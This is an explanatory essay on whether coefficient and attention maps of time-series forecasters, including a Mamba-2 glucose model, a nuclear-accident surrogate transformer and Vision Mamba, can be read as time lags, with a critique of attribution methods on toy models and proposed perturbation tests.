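People read the columns of a forecaster's map as time lags. Isaac and colleagues trained SSM-CGM, a forecaster built on Mamba-2, on glucose and wearable-sensor data from 741 people, each recorded for eight to ten days. It predicts the next hour from the previous 12, 24 or 48 hours. For its temporal map, they sum the absolute values of the coefficients across channels and apply a softmax to the logarithm of the result. At the setting they used, the softmax's exponential cancels the logarithm, so each entry is divided by its row total, apart from a tiny constant. The map therefore shows each entry's share of the total coefficient size in its row, but not the signs of the coefficients or the size of the inputs.

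That is enough for claim (a), that a layer gives a position a large coefficient. Isaac and colleagues found that recent readings dominated and that individuals had peaks at particular lags. They describe these peaks as moments the model must retain to improve its forecasts. That description makes claim (b), that the output depends on the input, and testing it requires rerunning the model with the reading at that lag changed. They already ran a similar test on future inputs, where raising a person's heart rate for the coming hour by two standard deviations lowered the forecast by up to 5.0 mg/dL on average. The same procedure would work on a past reading.

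They also report that deeper layers put more weight on earlier steps, and call this consistent with slower dynamics and circadian structure (the body's daily rhythm). This is claim (c), that the data have a dependency at that lag, and the maps give it little support. The maps cover only the last 60 steps, or five hours, so they cannot show a 24-hour cycle. They also average over people whose recordings ended at different times of day, so each column mixes mornings with evenings. And because the model receives the time of day as an input, it can follow a daily rhythm without any memory of the previous day.

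The columns don't correspond exactly to lags either. Each position contains recent glucose values, their differences and rolling statistics as well as the current reading, so a bright cell one step back may reflect much older information. The meal flags can also contain information from later times. A separate network estimated them from six-hour stretches of glucose, processing each stretch forwards and backwards, so a flag at 9:00 can reflect glucose measured after 9:00. SSM-CGM also receives the flags for the hour it forecasts. If the researchers computed those flags from the complete record, the flags contain information about the glucose values the model is predicting.

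The forecasting errors are this study's best evidence about long memory. The table gives the mean absolute error in mg/dL for SSM-CGM and for the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecaster that combines an LSTM with attention.

| History available | SSM-CGM | Temporal Fusion Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 5.97 | 6.07 |
| 24 hours | 5.66 | 6.06 |
| 48 hours | 5.40 | 5.77 |

SSM-CGM improved by about 5% with each doubling, so it appears to benefit from history more than 12 hours old. This doesn't identify a lag, because a longer record also shows how high and how variable a person's glucose usually is, which would help even if no particular hour of the previous day mattered. The transformer gained almost nothing from the step to 24 hours, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the data. Isaac and colleagues call their interpretability results associational and hypothesis-generating,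 which is an accurate description of the lag peaks.

### A window that limits what attention can show

*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* presents a transformer that imitates a slow simulator of reactor accidents. It forecasts 72 hours, one step at a time, and feeds each prediction back in as input. In the main configuration, its input is ten steps of 15 minutes, so attention can reach back at most 2.25 hours. The map therefore cannot show an event from five hours earlier, even if that event strongly affected the reactor.

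In the scenario the researchers examined most closely, the latest step in the window had the largest attention weight 94.3% of the time. The median across a sample of 42 scenarios was 95.0%. The mean look-back was 0.9 hours, which is longer than these percentages suggest and close to the 1.1 hours that equal weights on all ten steps would give. Although the latest step usually had the largest weight, its median weight was only 0.29, and the rest was spread over the older steps.

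The choice of summary also matters, because an average over overlapping windows can hide events that a maximum reveals. As the window slides forward, each moment of the accident occupies all ten positions in turn. If the ten weights stayed the same from window to window, the average weight on every moment would be 0.1, however they were distributed across the positions. The researchers found that the average did stay at 0.1, but the largest weight each moment received varied much more, rising to 0.8 during a burst of rapid change about 20 hours into the accident.

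A second set of weights combines the ten steps just before the prediction. In 38 of the 42 scenarios, these weights were higher when the reactor's condition was changing quickly, although the typical correlation was weak, at 0.27. This supports claim (a) but is little evidence for or against claim (c), because the inputs include the current state of the safety systems. If a pump stopped 20 hours ago, the latest step still shows that it is off, so the model can capture the physical effect of that failure without using inputs from that far back.

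The same study shows that whether a model needs a wide window depends on the task. When the model predicted one step (15 minutes) ahead from true data, windows of 3, 10 and 30 steps gave almost the same error (0.0058, 0.0055 and 0.0057 on a normalised scale), so most of a 30-step map would describe inputs the model could do without. The older steps helped when a version trained partly on its own predictions had to forecast the full 72 hours and its mistakes accumulated. Its mean absolute error was 0.0519 with three steps, 0.0257 with ten and 0.0207 with 30.

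### When past inputs predict one another

Consecutive glucose readings are so similar that each nearly determines the next, which makes it hard to tell which lag a model uses. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint, examines whether attribution methods can recover a forecaster's dependency graph. In this graph, an arrow joins an input to the forecast if the forecast still depends on that input once all the other inputs are known. An explanation is "DAG-faithful" if it implies the same dependencies as this directed acyclic graph (DAG).

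The experiments use three tiny models with an older input $x_1$ and a newer input $x_2$:

- Model A computes $\beta x_2$ and ignores the older input.
- Model B computes $\beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$ and uses both.
- Model C computes $\beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$, on data in which $x_2$ always equals $\delta x_1$. The bracket is then always zero, so its forecasts are identical to those of model A.

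In models A and B, the newer input is $\delta x_1$ plus noise. According to the preprint, a good method should give the older input a score of zero in models A and C and a positive score in model B.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
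| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FIT and WinIT replace an input with a value that a second model generates from the rest of the data, which keeps the altered record realistic. They never wrongly credited an input, but they missed the real dependency in model B. Dynamask, which replaces inputs with a smoothed version of the series, barely detected that dependency. The preprint counts Dynamask's score of 0.01 as a success but the same score from TS-MULE in model A as a failure. Both verdicts depend on treating any score above zero as an arrow.

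Whether the scores for model C are errors depends on the claim. The older input has a coefficient of $-\gamma\delta$ in the formula, so claim (a) holds. Changing that input alone would change the forecast, so claim (b) holds too. The score should be zero only if we ask about records that can actually occur. This is the choice between "true to the model" and "true to the data" that Chen and colleagues described. Model C would fail the check that the preprint proposes for real data, which is to change an input that has no arrow, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the forecast stays the same.

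The definition has another problem in model C, where $x_1$ determines $x_2$ exactly. The newer input also adds nothing once the older one is known, so by the same rule neither input should have an arrow. The preprint also offers a proof that SHAP credits the older input in a case like model A. The proof holds for the version of SHAP that preserves correlations. It cannot hold for the version that breaks them, because model A never reads the older input, and KernelSHAP accordingly scored that input 0.00.

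These are toy models with two time steps, and the preprint includes no test of its argument about attention weights. But model C shows a limit on reading lags, because two forecasters can agree on every realistic record and still place their coefficients at different lags. We therefore can't use accuracy to determine which placement is right. With glucose readings every five minutes, a peak at 36 readings instead of 35 probably has no physiological meaning. Summing the weights over bands of perhaps half an hour gives a more stable result, and removing a whole band at once is a better test of that result than removing a single reading.

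### Changing the order and shifting the record

In Vision Mamba, the lags between patches of a picture come from the order in which the model reads them. A picture has no time order, but the model has to read its patches as a sequence. Suppose it divides a picture into 14 rows of 14 patches and reads them row by row. A patch and the one directly below it are then 14 steps apart, and with a decay factor of 0.9 per step, the decay between them is about 0.23. If the model read the same picture column by column, they would be one step apart and the decay would be 0.9. Reading in both directions, as Vision Mamba does, doesn't bring them closer.

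If a model reads a picture 14 patches wide row by row, and vertical neighbours matter to it, the map will have a bright line 14 steps from the diagonal. The line's position reflects the width of the picture, though it could be mistaken for a 14-step cycle in a time series. To separate the effects of reading order from other patterns, we can train a second copy of the model on column order, arrange both maps by position in the picture, and keep the patterns that appear in both. Feeding reordered patches to the original model is quicker, but the result also depends on how that model handles an order it wasn't trained on.

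For records with a real time order, we can use a milder version of this control. In a 48-hour glucose record, for example, we can swap two stretches from the first day and recompute the map. If the bright cells move with the stretches, they depend on content, but if the profile stays in place, it comes mainly from position. In a layer with fixed coefficients, the profile always stays in place, as follows from the formula.

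Shifted inputs can separate the possible causes of a single peak. Suppose the noon row has a peak 36 readings back, at 9:00, when the person ate breakfast. The peak may belong to the lag, the meal or the time of day, and each possibility predicts a different result:

| Change | If it belongs to the lag | If it belongs to the meal | If it belongs to the time of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move breakfast to 8:00 | 36 readings back | 48 | 36 |
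| Forecast from 13:00 instead of noon | 36 | 48 | 48 |
| Label every reading one hour later | 36 | 36 | 48 |

If breakfast is moved, the insulin dose and the glucose rise should move with it to keep the record realistic. The test that changes the labels should shift only the time-of-day inputs. The forecasts from these runs are as useful as the maps. If the peak moves with breakfast but removing breakfast leaves the forecast unchanged, the peak reflects the meal's coefficient, and the forecast does not depend on the meal.
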